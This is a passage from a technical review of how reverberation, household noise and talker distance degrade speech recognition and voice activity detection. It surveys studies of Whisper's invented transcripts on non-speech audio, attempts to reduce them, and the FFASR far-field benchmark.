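Some reverberation is helpful. At the smart speaker, the direct sound is barely louder than the household noise. Reflections in the first 50 milliseconds arrive at about 64 dB, and human hearing fuses them with the direct sound into one louder voice. Without them, the talker would be much harder to make out over the noise.

Moderate reverberation does little damage in listening tests. In *Reverberation exacerbates effects of interruption on auditory spatial selective attention*, people recalled spoken syllables slightly better with classroom reverberation than with none, and worse with concert-hall reverberation.

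Early reflections can help machines as well. Venkatesh and colleagues trained networks to clean up speech from a distant microphone. In a small room, the predicted listener rating rose from 2.56 to 2.83 when the networks were trained to keep the first 80 milliseconds of reflections instead of the direct sound alone. Keeping them didn't help within half a metre of the talker. Early reflections also carry information about the room. When Neri and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far away a talker was, its average error was 1.29 m with the full impulse response and 1.79 m without the early reflections.

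### How people adapt to a room

People also get used to a room quickly. Beeston describes experiments in which Anthony Watkins played listeners 11 versions of a word, ranging from a clear "sir" to a clear "stir", and asked which of the two they heard. Each version came within the phrase "OK, next you'll get … to click on". When the phrase and the word both came from nearby, listeners answered "sir" for about 3 of the 11 versions. When only the word had the reverberation of a distant talker, they answered "sir" for about 9, because reflections had filled the gap before the "t".

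Watkins then gave the phrase the same distant reverberation as the word. This put even more reflected sound into the gap, yet listeners again answered "sir" for only 3 or 4 versions. They had evidently learned from the phrase how sounds die away in that room. A phrase of rhythmic noise bursts could have the same effect, so the listeners did not need to understand the words. When Watkins reversed the reverberation, so that sounds swelled up instead of fading, the benefit disappeared.

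It is less clear how general the effect is. Other researchers found that listeners using both ears improved considerably after about 850 milliseconds of exposure, but in one of their experiments only 2 of 14 listeners improved with a single ear. Listeners in Beeston's tests, which used natural speech from 20 talkers, did adapt with one ear, within about a second. *Noises on*, a review of how the brain handles noise, reports that people with normal hearing cope fairly easily even where reflections are stronger than the direct sound, as they are at the smart speaker.

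A person answering a question from across the living room has usually had minutes to get used to the room's reverberation. A device that starts listening at its wake word may have only half a second of speech before the command begins, so even a recogniser able to adapt as people do would have little speech to adapt to.

### Why T60 alone is a poor guide

A room can be described by a single T60, but how hard speech is for a voice model to recognise varies within the room. In the example room, a phone at 0.3 m has a higher C50 with a T60 of 1 second (6.6 dB) than a smart speaker at 3 m has with a T60 of half a second (4.9 dB). Measurements show a still larger effect of distance. *HOMULA-RIR* (2024) recorded impulse responses throughout one room, and C50 fell from 2.5 dB at the front row to −6.8 dB at the back. The simple formulas cannot reproduce this drop because they treat the reflected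 sound as equally strong everywhere, so they may overestimate C50 for a microphone at the far end of a long room.

C50 probably predicts recognition better than T60 because it takes account of both decay time and distance. Gamper, Emmanouilidou and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting word error rate for reverberant speech*, convolved clean speech with 15,167 measured impulse responses and compared 15 measures of reverberation. C50 and a few closely related measures predicted the word error rate best, and T60 did worse. The absolute correlation between C50 and the error rate averaged 0.78 across four recognisers. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) also prefers C50 for the same reason.

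Gamper and colleagues trained two recognisers on clean speech alone. The better one's error rate rose from 8.7% on clean recordings to 56.2% on reverberant ones. These figures are now dated, and some of the impulse responses came from concert halls.

### What reverberation alone does to current models

Few recent tests isolate reverberation. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) does, using 2,000 utterances from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook readings, each convolved with one impulse response. Every clean recording has a reverberant copy with the same voice and words, and neither has added noise. Goswami set 400 pairs aside and ran five sizes of the recogniser Whisper on the other 1,600.

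| Whisper size | Reported WER, clean (%) | Reported WER, reverberant (%) | Penalty (points) | Character error penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 54.88 | 70.38 | 15.50 | 3.80 |
| base | 46.50 | 57.94 | 11.44 | 1.80 |
| small | 35.88 | 43.31 | 7.44 | 0.99 |
| medium | 30.06 | 36.00 | 5.94 | 0.48 |
| large-v3 | 29.00 | 31.31 | 2.31 | 1.44 |

The penalty shrinks as the model grows, from 15.50 to 2.31 percentage points. But the numbers are very unlikely to be true word error rates. *RIR-Mega-Speech*, by the same author and with the same kind of recordings, reported an error rate of only 5.20% for Whisper small on clean speech. Each rate behind these penalties is also an exact multiple of 1/1,600, as it would be if the program had counted the clips containing at least one mistake. If so, reverberation raised the share of imperfect transcripts from 55% to 70% for the smallest model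 and from 29% to 31% for the largest.

The trend in character error rates, which count wrong letters, is less regular, and medium has the smallest penalty. Large-v3 made mistakes in fewer clips than medium but got more characters wrong overall, so its mistakes must have been longer, which would fit an occasional hallucination.

The rooms are another limitation. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* describes its impulse responses as real and measured, but *RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2025), the source of the collection, states that all of them are simulations of box-shaped rooms. Floors run up to 25 by 30 m and ceilings from 3 to 9 m, so the collection has no living rooms with 2.5 m ceilings.

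*RIR-Mega-Speech*, which uses the same collection, reports more believable error rates. On 1,500 pairs of clean and reverberant recordings, Whisper small had an error rate of 5.20% on the clean speech and 7.70% on the reverberant speech. The rate was about 6% where T60 was 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% where it was 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. Errors were most frequent where a long T60 coincided with a low direct-to-reverberant ratio, and most of the 25 worst transcripts, all with error rates above 50%, came from these conditions.

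The modest average probably understates the problem for a smart speaker, because the corpus had a median direct-to-reverberant ratio of 6.6 dB. This is close to the ratio for the phone at 0.3 m in the example room and about 20 dB higher than the ratio for the speaker at 3 m.

Tests built on LibriSpeech may also overstate how well recognisers handle reverberation, because a model can partly recognise the test. Lebryk and colleagues found that several leading models reproduce quirks of the reference transcripts in public test sets, even where the audio contradicts them, and that this behaviour can persist under added noise and reverberation.

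Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) cover more languages and kinds of speech in *Back to Basics*. They tested seven recognisers on read sentences and recorded conversations, varying one factor at a time. In the reverberation test, they set T60 to 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds. In the distance test, they kept T60 fixed, with the microphone 4, 8 or 16 m away. The table gives average error rates in percent, by word for English and by character for the other languages.

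| Speech | Version | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Original | 4.1 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Read | Reverberation | 9.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Read | Distance | 15.8 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 19.1 |
| Conversation | Original | 19.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Conversation | Reverberation | 31.9 | 25.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| Conversation | Distance | 26.0 | 23.1 | 33.7 | 40.1 |

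In every language, reverberation raised the error rate by more percentage points in conversation than in read speech, and in Japanese and Korean it more than doubled the conversational error rate. People run words together when they chat, which leaves shorter gaps for the reverberant tail to fill. Home requests probably fall between the two. The averages reflect harsher conditions than most homes have, since few living rooms have a T60 of 1.6 seconds or are 16 m long. Those conditions don't affect the original recordings, which already show how much harder conversation is than read speech.

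Recognising who is speaking can be even more fragile, depending on the model. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025) convolved voice samples with measured and simulated impulse responses and tested two speaker-recognition networks on them. ECAPA-TDNN stayed robust up to a T60 of about 1 second. TitaNet-L failed badly above 0.25 seconds, and the T60 of the example room and nearly every other living room is longer than that.

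## Non-speech background noise

Background noise hides parts of speech. Unlike reverberation, which occurs only when someone speaks, it also continues during pauses, when a device may mistake it for speech.

What counts as noise depends on the task. The clink of plates is noise (n in the signal equation) for a speech recogniser, but it is the signal (s) for a sound-event detector, a program that reports events such as breaking glass. For the detector, a person talking over the plates is noise.

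A fan or a running tap makes steady noise, whose level and mix of frequencies barely change from one second to the next. Cutlery or a slammed cupboard makes sudden noise, which lasts a fraction of a second and may be far louder than the speech. Music changes constantly but, like speech, has pitch and rhythm. Real homes mix these kinds of noise. *A study of speech distortion conditions in real scenarios* (Ribas, Vincent and Calvo, 2016) criticises testing on random noise, or on separately recorded sounds added together, because real scenes vary over time in ways that are hard to simulate.

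### Masking

A noise masks a speech sound when it is strong enough at the same frequencies at the same time. Vowels are loud and have most of their energy below about 3,000 Hz. Consonants such as "f", "th" and "s" are weaker hisses that extend to much higher frequencies, so the hiss of running water masks them at a much lower volume than it would need to mask a vowel.

Suppose someone asks the smart speaker in the example room to set an alarm for "five". "Five" and "nine" have the same vowel, and "set an alarm for" fits both, so a recogniser has only the consonants to tell them apart. The vowel reaches the speaker at about 65 dB. An "n" is typically about 13 dB weaker than a strong vowel, a "v" 17 dB weaker and an "f" 21 dB weaker, which puts them at 52, 48 and 44 dB. In household noise of 50 dB, the vowel is 15 dB above the noise and the "n" 2 dB above it, but the "v" and "f" are below it.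 "Nine" is still just recognisable, but "five" sounds something like "I". If the tap runs harder and the noise rises to 55 dB, the "n" is below the noise too, and both words are reduced to the same vowel.

This calculation leaves out reverberation and compares total levels, whereas masking works frequency by frequency. Most of the energy of an "n" is at low frequencies, so a rumbling fan could hide it and leave the "f" audible. The vowel also changes slightly at its edges depending on the consonants around it, which gives a recogniser another clue to what they are.

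### Why one SNR figure can mislead

Researchers usually describe the noise in a test recording with a single signal-to-noise ratio. Including long pauses when averaging the speech level lowers that ratio, even though the words are no harder to hear.

Counting only the moments with speech has the opposite weakness, because it ignores noise between the words. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between fragments of speech. Although the noise covered no words, the average error rate rose more than fourfold on conversational English, to 87.6%, and about sevenfold on Korean conversation, to 140.5%. The increase was much smaller on read English, at about 2.5 percentage points, and on Chinese conversation, at about 10. These are averages, so one or two recognisers that produced long runs of invented text may account for much of the increase.

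The effect of noise also depends on its spectrum. If a refrigerator hums at 100 Hz, and the hum and the speech are both at 60 dB, the plain SNR is 0 dB. A-weighting subtracts 19 dB from a 100 Hz tone but only about 5 dB from casual speech, so the A-weighted SNR is about 14 dB. The A-weighted figure better indicates how easily a person would follow the words, and a simple filter could remove the hum.

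One noise can be harder for a speech detector than another at the same SNR. In *Window Size Matters*, Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran speech detectors on a test set of about seven hours of English audiobook speech mixed with nine families of noise at SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random frame of speech as more speech-like than a random frame without speech, so guessing gives 0.5. On babble, the detector TEN VAD scored 0.509 at −5 dB and 0.916 at 20 dB, whereas on most other noises it scored above 0.95 at high SNRs.

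A single SNR for a whole recording doesn't show when the noise occurred. If someone dictates a 25-word message in ten seconds, including the phrase "but no nuts", a dropped spoon might clatter for 0.2 seconds over the word "no", 7 dB louder than the speech, in an otherwise silent room. The clatter fills only 2% of the recording, so averaging its energy over the ten seconds lowers its level by 17 dB, to 10 dB below the speech. The recording therefore has a respectable SNR of 10 dB, but the SNR during "no" is −7 dB. A fan that spread the same energy evenly over the ten seconds would give the same overall SNR and probably leave the word audible. The word error rate doesn't reflect the damage either, because losing "no" is an error of only 4% but reverses the request about nuts.

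### How people change their voices in noise

People involuntarily raise their voices in noise, which is called the Lombard effect. Ribas and colleagues cite increases of 0.5 to 0.7 dB for each decibel of noise. They measured 0.69 dB per decibel in 4,560 sentences that people read to a tablet on buses, in cafés and in the street, which is close to the rate Pearsons and colleagues measured decades earlier. So if a running tap raises the noise around a talker from 50 to 60 dB, the talker's voice rises by about 6 dB and the SNR falls by about 4 dB instead of 10.

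The voice also rises in pitch, more of its energy moves to higher frequencies, vowels get longer, and consonants such as "s" and "t" get shorter. *Voice Conversion for Lombard Speaking Style* (2025) notes that listeners understand this speech better in noise than ordinary speech, and that the effect varies with the noise, the talker and the listener's reactions. But intelligibility drops abruptly once talkers start to shout, according to Ribas and colleagues.

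Adding noise to a quiet recording reproduces none of these changes. Researchers can set a realistic SNR, but the voice is still that of someone speaking in a quiet room. *Deep Speech* (2014), which describes an early neural recogniser, addressed this by playing loud noise through headphones while people recorded sentences. The microphone picked up Lombard speech without the noise, so noise could be mixed in later. Recordings made in noisy homes also avoid the problem, but researchers cannot vary the noise in them afterwards.

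### Recognition with music and with other noise

Few recent tests report recognition separately for each type of noise. One that does is *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a broad evaluation of voice AI by the company Hume AI. It uses short clips from public online videos, 145 with music behind the speech and 315 with noise, and at least three people checked each clip's transcript. The test ran 40 recognisers on these clips.

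| Background | Median WER, all systems (%) | WER, ten leading systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 4.84 | 2.63–3.96 |
| Noise | 20.45 | 12.46–19.51 |

The leading systems transcribe speech over music almost as well as clean speech, but they get at least one word in eight wrong over noise. CrisperWhisper, a retrained version of Whisper, had the widest gap, with error rates of 7.33% over music and 57.20% over noise.

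The result does not show that a running tap does more harm than a kitchen radio. The noise group includes crowd chatter and restaurant sound, and Ayllon and colleagues attribute the gap to noise that contains speech. Many of the errors may therefore come from babble or competing speech, so 20.45% is not a figure for dishes or running water. The team also sorted existing clips instead of mixing sounds at fixed SNRs, so the noise may have been louder than the music. Video makers often lay music quietly under a finished voice recording, whereas a radio in a living room reaches the microphone with its own reflections and may be as loud as the talker.

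### When noise passes for speech

A speech detector that mistakes noise for speech passes the noise on to later models, and in a voice agent the mistake can interrupt a reply. The simplest detectors, which measure only energy, are the most prone to this error. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, an energy detector scored 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with about 0.92 for TEN VAD. Three-quarters of the frames contained speech, so a program labelling every frame as speech would have an F1 score of 0.854, almost the same as the energy detector's score of about 0.855.

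TEN VAD's code includes a pitch estimator, and Kumar and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this explains both its strength and its weakness. Voiced speech and babble have a pitch, but most household noise does not. Music would be expected to cause trouble for the same reason, and *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* (2026) reports that all three detectors it compared tended to mark music as speech.

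Even a strong detector can do badly on recordings that contain no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Silero VAD, a widely used neural detector, classified only 61% of clips correctly on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Silero did as well as TEN VAD when it received frames of roughly the length it was designed for. The two results are compatible because one short false detection makes a whole clip count as wrong.

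Television produces both background noise, such as music, applause and sound effects, and competing speech in the form of dialogue. A good speech detector should mark that dialogue as speech, so noise robustness alone cannot solve the problem. At the volume viewers usually choose, the dialogue may reach a smart speaker at roughly the same strength as the user's voice. The device has to work out which voice is the user's, for instance from how it sounds or the direction it comes from.

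*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone system that alerts friends when someone seems to be in distress. One volunteer set off far more false alarms than the others, largely because of music and television. These alarms came in long unbroken runs, so the system could suppress many of them by looking at the pattern of alarms over time. This method suits an alarm that can be delayed, but a smart speaker has to decide within a second or so whether to answer.

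### Why recognisers invent text

A speech recogniser that receives noise without speech should return an empty transcript, but many return words. Whisper is the most studied example. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into an internal representation, and its decoder then writes the transcript one piece of a word at a time, choosing each piece based on the encoded sound and the text so far. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains the failure by describing the decoder as a language model guided by sound. When the sound offers little evidence, the decoder writes whatever text is likely, partly because it has had little training in producing no text.

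The training data probably made this worse. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking the transcripts by hand (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). Silence, music or noise could therefore have been paired with unrelated text. The text Whisper invents fits this explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), "thank you" made up 25% of the text that Whisper large-v3 produced for non-speech sounds, and "thanks for watching" made up another 10%. Some transcripts credited a subtitling group.

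As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a passage contains no speech, and its software discards the passage if that probability is above 0.6 and the decoder's confidence in its text is low. Aparin and colleagues found that the decoder often has high confidence in text it has made up, so the software doesn't discard it.

If the decoder's tendency to continue text causes the invented words, a recogniser without such a decoder should invent fewer. Wang and colleagues compared Whisper with a Conformer-CTC model, which labels each moment of sound separately and can label it blank. On UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and drilling, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of clips and the Conformer-CTC model for 13.52%. This supports the explanation, although the two models also differ in size and training data.

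Other recognisers also invent text, even when someone is speaking. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, including NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet and several versions of Whisper, on 3,611 clips from real business calls. Annotators found invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips, depending on the system. The researchers picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so everyday rates would be much lower.

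### How often it happens

In the largest study on non-speech sound, Barański and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech or music. The model output words for 40.3% of them. This rate varied only moderately with the type of sound, from 31.4% to 48.9% across six categories.

Clip length made a much bigger difference. The team cut or repeated 200 sounds to make clips of fixed lengths, and Whisper invented text in 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the 30-second clips. The team also added non-speech sound before, after or on both sides of spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed perfectly. They detected invented or endlessly repeated text in 11.9% of the files with ten-second additions and 44.5% of those with 30-second additions. A home device that keeps listening long after a command ends creates similar recordings.

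Ordinary household sounds can make Whisper invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples in which Whisper transcribed the sound of frying as "you" and a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog". Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language impairment. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common for people who paused longer.

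Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count differently. For the same model on the same city sounds, Wang and colleagues report 99.97%, counting any output at all; Aparin and colleagues report 95.98%, counting clips that passed Whisper's safeguard; and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 76.08%, after discarding every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6. Zolkepli found a similar spread within a single test of 42 clips of near-silence, where Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of the clips but wrote something, if only a full stop, on all of them.

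### Attempts to reduce invented text

Several teams have tried to fix Whisper itself. The table shows their results for large-v3 on the city sounds and the word error rate on clean audiobook speech.

| Method | Clips with invented text, before and after (%) | WER on clean speech, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, retraining three attention heads | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
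| Aparin and colleagues, steering two encoder layers | 95.98 → 19.88 | 2.11 → 3.70 |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, gated projection | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, projection always on | 76.08 → 0.87 | 4.06 → 12.95 |

Wang and colleagues switched off attention heads in the decoder, the units that control which earlier text it uses, to find which ones caused the model to invent text. Switching off three of the 20 reduced the rate of invented text to 24.10%. They then switched these three back on and retrained only them, on 105 hours of non-speech sound paired with empty transcripts. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, the rate of invented text fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100%.

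Aparin and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Whisper's encoder while it ran, without changing the model's weights. They used a second network to break that activity into thousands of features, found the few that best predicted invented text, and shifted them in the opposite direction. English transcription stayed fairly accurate, but the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9.29% to 59.92%.

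Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal states for sounds that did and did not lead to invented text, then removed the main differences as Whisper ran. A gated version makes this correction only when Whisper already predicts that there is probably no speech. It discarded 2.86% of clean spoken sentences, compared with 0.04% for unmodified Whisper and 10.50% when the correction was always on. Their results are also strong evidence for using an ordinary speech detector. With one in front of Whisper, the rate of invented text averaged 5.24% over three sets of sounds, against 4.09% for the gated method, and the detector discarded no real speech.

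Barański and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 on speech with added non-speech sound. Whisper alone had a word error rate of 104.8% because it produced so much extra text. Silero VAD, a voice activity detector, cut this to 8.0%. A filter that deletes repetitions and known invented phrases cut it to 17.1%, and the two together cut it to 6.5%. However, the detector may let music through, and the filter has to keep "thank you" because people really say it.

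Zolkepli showed that a model can appear to have stopped inventing words when it has only become less likely to write anything. One version of Whisper, which a Malaysian team had retrained partly on non-speech sound, wrote words on only 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7% for the original model. But it also recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original.

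To teach the model to tell spoken phrases from invented ones, Zolkepli generated 22,845 clips of synthetic speech containing phrases that Whisper tends to invent, and trained on these alongside non-speech sound with empty transcripts. Across 33 pairs of otherwise identical training runs, adding the spoken phrases reduced invented text on real voice-free recordings in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words on 2.4% of the near-silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. However, its error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. It also still wrote words on 47.8% of the voice-free recordings taken mostly from online videos, and these recordings sound more like a home than the near-silent clips do.

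## How the three distortions combine

Most of the tests described so far varied one distortion and held the others constant. In a home, all three change at once when someone takes a step back from a smart speaker.

### What distance does in the example room

Between the phone at 0.3 m and the smart speaker at 3 m, the direct sound falls by 20 dB while the reflected sound stays at about 65 dB. Decibel levels do not add arithmetically, so 50.5 dB of direct sound and 65 dB of reflected sound combine to 65.1 dB at the smart speaker. The total speech level therefore falls by only about 6 dB.

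| Quantity (dB) | Phone, 0.3 m | Smart speaker, 3 m | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct speech | 70.5 | 50.5 | −20.0 |
| All speech, with reflections | 71.5 | 65.1 | −6.4 |
| Household noise | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SNR, counting all speech | 21.5 | 15.1 | −6.4 |
| SNR, counting direct speech only | 20.5 | 0.5 | −20.0 |
| C50 | 12.3 | 4.9 | −7.4 |

Early reflections help the smart speaker recognize speech, but late ones blur the words, so neither the ordinary SNR nor a measure of the direct sound alone shows how hard its task is. The ordinary SNR of 15 dB makes the task look easy, because the speech has more than five times the amplitude of the noise, but it includes the late reflections as speech. Counting only the direct sound as speech makes the task look nearly hopeless, but leaves out the early reflections.

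Acousticians measure the combined effect with the useful-to-detrimental ratio, which compares the direct sound and the first 50 milliseconds of reflections with the late reflections and noise together. At the smart speaker, the useful sound is at 63.9 dB, the late reflections are at 59 dB and the noise is at 50 dB, which gives a ratio of 4.4 dB. The phone's ratio is 11.8 dB. Removing the noise would raise the smart speaker's ratio only to 4.9 dB, so by this measure reverberation causes most of the degradation there. Noise matters as much as reverberation once it reaches 59 dB, the level of the late reflections. With noise at 65 dB, the ratio drops to about −2 dB.

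The ratio treats all frequencies alike, so it misses some of the extra harm that noise and reverberation do together. In the alarm request, 50 dB of noise covered the "f" and "v" of "five" but left the "n" of "nine" about 2 dB above it, before accounting for reverberation. The vowel in "nine" reaches the smart speaker at about 65 dB, and its tail takes roughly 110 milliseconds to fade to the 52 dB of the final "n", by which time a short "n" has ended. Noise from a tap hides the faint, high-pitched hisses while the vowel's tail hides the low-frequency consonant after it, so the recogniser can't use one cue to make up for losing the other.

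Loudness, SNR and clarity are separate quantities, and a change that improves one may not improve the others. The table shows how five changes would affect the smart speaker.

| Change | Speech level (dB) | SNR (dB) | C50 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device doubles its amplification | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| The noise falls by 10 dB | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| The talker speaks 6 dB louder | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Someone removes the carpet, curtains and sofa | +3 | about 0 | −5 |
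| The talker comes to within 0.3 m | +6 | +6 | +7 |

Emptying a room makes speech louder because the bare surfaces absorb less sound. Noise made in the room gets louder too, so the SNR stays about the same, but the added reverberation makes the words much harder to make out. Only moving closer to the microphone improves speech level, SNR and the ratio of direct to reverberant sound together.

### Why the order of the steps matters in a simulation

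Researchers who simulate these distortions have to choose an order, and the choice changes what they test. Suppose a program starts with speech at 65 dB and noise at 50 dB and applies a cut of 12 dB. If it weakens the speech and then adds the noise, the result is

y = g · (h * s) + n

with speech at 53 dB, noise at 50 dB and an SNR of 3 dB. If it weakens the finished mixture, the result is

y = g · (h * s + n)

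with speech at 53 dB, noise at 38 dB and an SNR of 15 dB, the same as before. Weakening only the speech imitates a quieter talker. Weakening the mixture imitates a microphone with its gain turned down, which software can easily undo.

Adding noise before the reverberation causes a different error. Convolving the sum of speech and noise gives h * s + h * n, so the tap gets the same reflections as the voice, as if both sounds came from the same place. Noise recorded in a real room already contains that room's reflections, so convolving it would add a second room's. The cleanest method starts with noise recorded without reflections and convolves each source with its own impulse response.

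It also matters whether researchers set the SNR at the sources or at the microphone. Suppose a voice measures 60 dB at one metre and a running tap measures 50 dB at the same distance, so the SNR at the sources is 10 dB. In the example room, a smart speaker 3 m from both the talker and the tap also receives an SNR of 10 dB. Moving the speaker to 0.4 m from the tap, while keeping it 3 m from the talker, lowers the SNR to 5 dB. A phone 0.3 m from the talker and 3 m from the tap receives 16 dB. The same SNR at the sources can therefore produce conditions that range from difficult to comfortable.

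### How FFASR works

FFASR, a benchmark by Saini and colleagues, is the most thorough recent test of the three distortions together. It takes its rules for cleaning up transcripts and its measure of speed from the public ranking that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). That ranking relies mostly on English recorded close to the microphone, where the best systems' scores are now too similar to tell them apart.

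Saini and colleagues recorded 15 people, nine men and six women, each reading the same 80 English sentences in an echo-free chamber. One annotator checked all 1,200 recordings and threw out 311 with mispronunciations, hesitations or defects, leaving 889. They then placed these voices in 14 simulated furnished rooms, including living spaces, offices, classrooms and restaurants.

Below 2,000 Hz, the simulator solves the equations of sound waves to capture how sound bends around furniture and resonates between walls. Above 2,000 Hz, it traces sound along straight paths, which takes far less computation. Most consonant energy lies above 2,000 Hz, so solving the wave equations mainly improves the simulation of vowels and the low hum of the room.

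Each clip goes through the same steps:

1. The program draws one or two noise sources, a room and the positions of talker, noises and microphone.
2. It convolves the voice and each noise with their own impulse responses.
3. It imitates a small device by removing sound below 70 Hz and adding electronic hiss.
4. It adds everything together and finds the moments that contain speech.
5. It measures the SNR over those moments and sorts the clip into a low band (−2 to 6 dB), a middle band (8 to 12 dB) or a high band (14 dB or more). It discards clips that fall between bands.

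The SNR label does not measure clarity, because the speech power in the ratio includes late reflections. C50 varied widely across the simulated rooms, so two clips in the same SNR band can differ greatly in how much reverberation blurs the speech.

The clips fall into nine conditions. One is the original echo-free speech. Three have a still talker in a room, one for each SNR band, and three more do the same with a moving talker. The last two are a matched pair from a single office, one with measured impulse responses and one with simulated ones. A full run covers 15,637 clips, or about 55 hours of sound.

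Saini and colleagues never release the test audio, so developers cannot train on it, either deliberately or by accidentally including it in data scraped from the web. Developers submit a model, which runs in isolation on the benchmark's own hardware.

### What FFASR found

The paper covers 24 publicly released systems and gives detailed results for the leading 15. The table shows their word error rates.

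| Condition | Mean WER (%) | Best system (%) | Worst system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field, echo-free | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Still talker, high SNR | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Still talker, middle SNR | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Still talker, low SNR | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |
| Moving talker, high SNR | 11.5 | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| Moving talker, middle SNR | 23.2 | 15.3 | 32.3 |
| Moving talker, low SNR | 43.5 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
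| Office, measured | 29.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| Office, simulated | 27.7 | 18.6 | 42.6 |

For a still talker, the error rate roughly doubles at each step from near-field speech to the high, middle and low bands. If errors on each word were independent, a system with the average error rate would get every word of a five-word request, such as "turn off the kitchen light", right about 80% of the time for near-field speech, 59% in the high band, 32% in the middle band and 7% in the low band. Real errors cluster in the worst clips, so the true shares of perfect transcripts are probably higher, but a drop of roughly this size explains why a device may work well in the morning and fail while someone is cooking.

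The gap between the best and worst systems also widens, from less than two percentage points on echo-free speech to nearly 29 in the low band. Much of that widening occurs because error rates rise overall. The worst system made 1.4 times as many errors as the best on echo-free speech, 2.3 times as many in the high band and 2.0 times as many in the low band. So a room with modest noise is enough to show which systems are fragile, and louder noise multiplies the errors of strong and weak systems by similar factors.

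Compressed models fared worst. Smaller versions of Whisper, made by training a reduced network to imitate the full one or by simplifying its internal matrices, matched the other models on echo-free speech but fell furthest behind in the low band. So did the most compact versions of NVIDIA's Canary. Large speech language models and well-trained transducers, a type of recogniser that writes text as it steps through the sound, held up better. This matters for homes because a recogniser that runs on the device, without sending sound to a server, usually has to be small. Saini and colleagues caution that better training might make small models hold up better.

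The most accurate systems were large and slow, and some speech language models took longer to transcribe a clip than the clip lasted. Transducers and recognisers that label each moment of sound separately ran ten to a hundred times faster with competitive accuracy.

The smallest Whisper models, which were outside the leading 15, did far worse in the low band. Whisper-base had a word error rate of 117% and whisper-tiny 137%, although both score below 10% on clean speech. Most of the errors were added words. The models repeated phrases or made up sentences during faint or noise-only stretches, as Whisper also does on sounds without speech.

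### A talker who moves

FFASR simulates walking by replacing the fixed impulse response with one that changes as the talker follows a path through the room over about six seconds of speech. The average penalty was 1.3 percentage points in the high band, 2.7 in the middle band and 2.2 in the low band.

Saini and colleagues had expected the effect of movement to grow steadily as the SNR fell. They suggest, but did not test, that loud noise hides the effect in the low band, while in the high band the systems have little accuracy to lose. Relative to the errors already present, movement added about 13% in both the high and middle bands and about 5% in the low band, which fits the idea that only loud noise hides the effect.

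The example room suggests why the penalty is small. When the talker walks from 1 m to 3 m away, the direct sound falls by 9.5 dB, but because of reflections, the total speech level falls by only about 1 dB and C50 by about 1.4 dB. The team calls the moving conditions a beta version, partly because the still and moving clips match only by SNR band. A clip may change bands when the talker walks, so some of the penalty could come from having different clips in each band.

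### Simulated rooms against a measured one

For the office comparison, Saini and colleagues measured 44 impulse responses in one room. The decay time was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels. They then simulated the same 44 responses and ran the recognisers on both sets.

The average absolute difference in error rate between the simulated and measured sets was 1.7 percentage points. The measured set was harder by 1.3 points on average. The paper treats the remaining gap as roughly random, but its 95% interval for the average gap, 0.7 to 1.9 points, excludes zero. The simulation therefore seems slightly too easy, though the effect is very small compared with the differences between the SNR bands. Among less robust systems the gap reached 12.7 points, so simulated scores are a less reliable guide to how those systems perform in real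 rooms.

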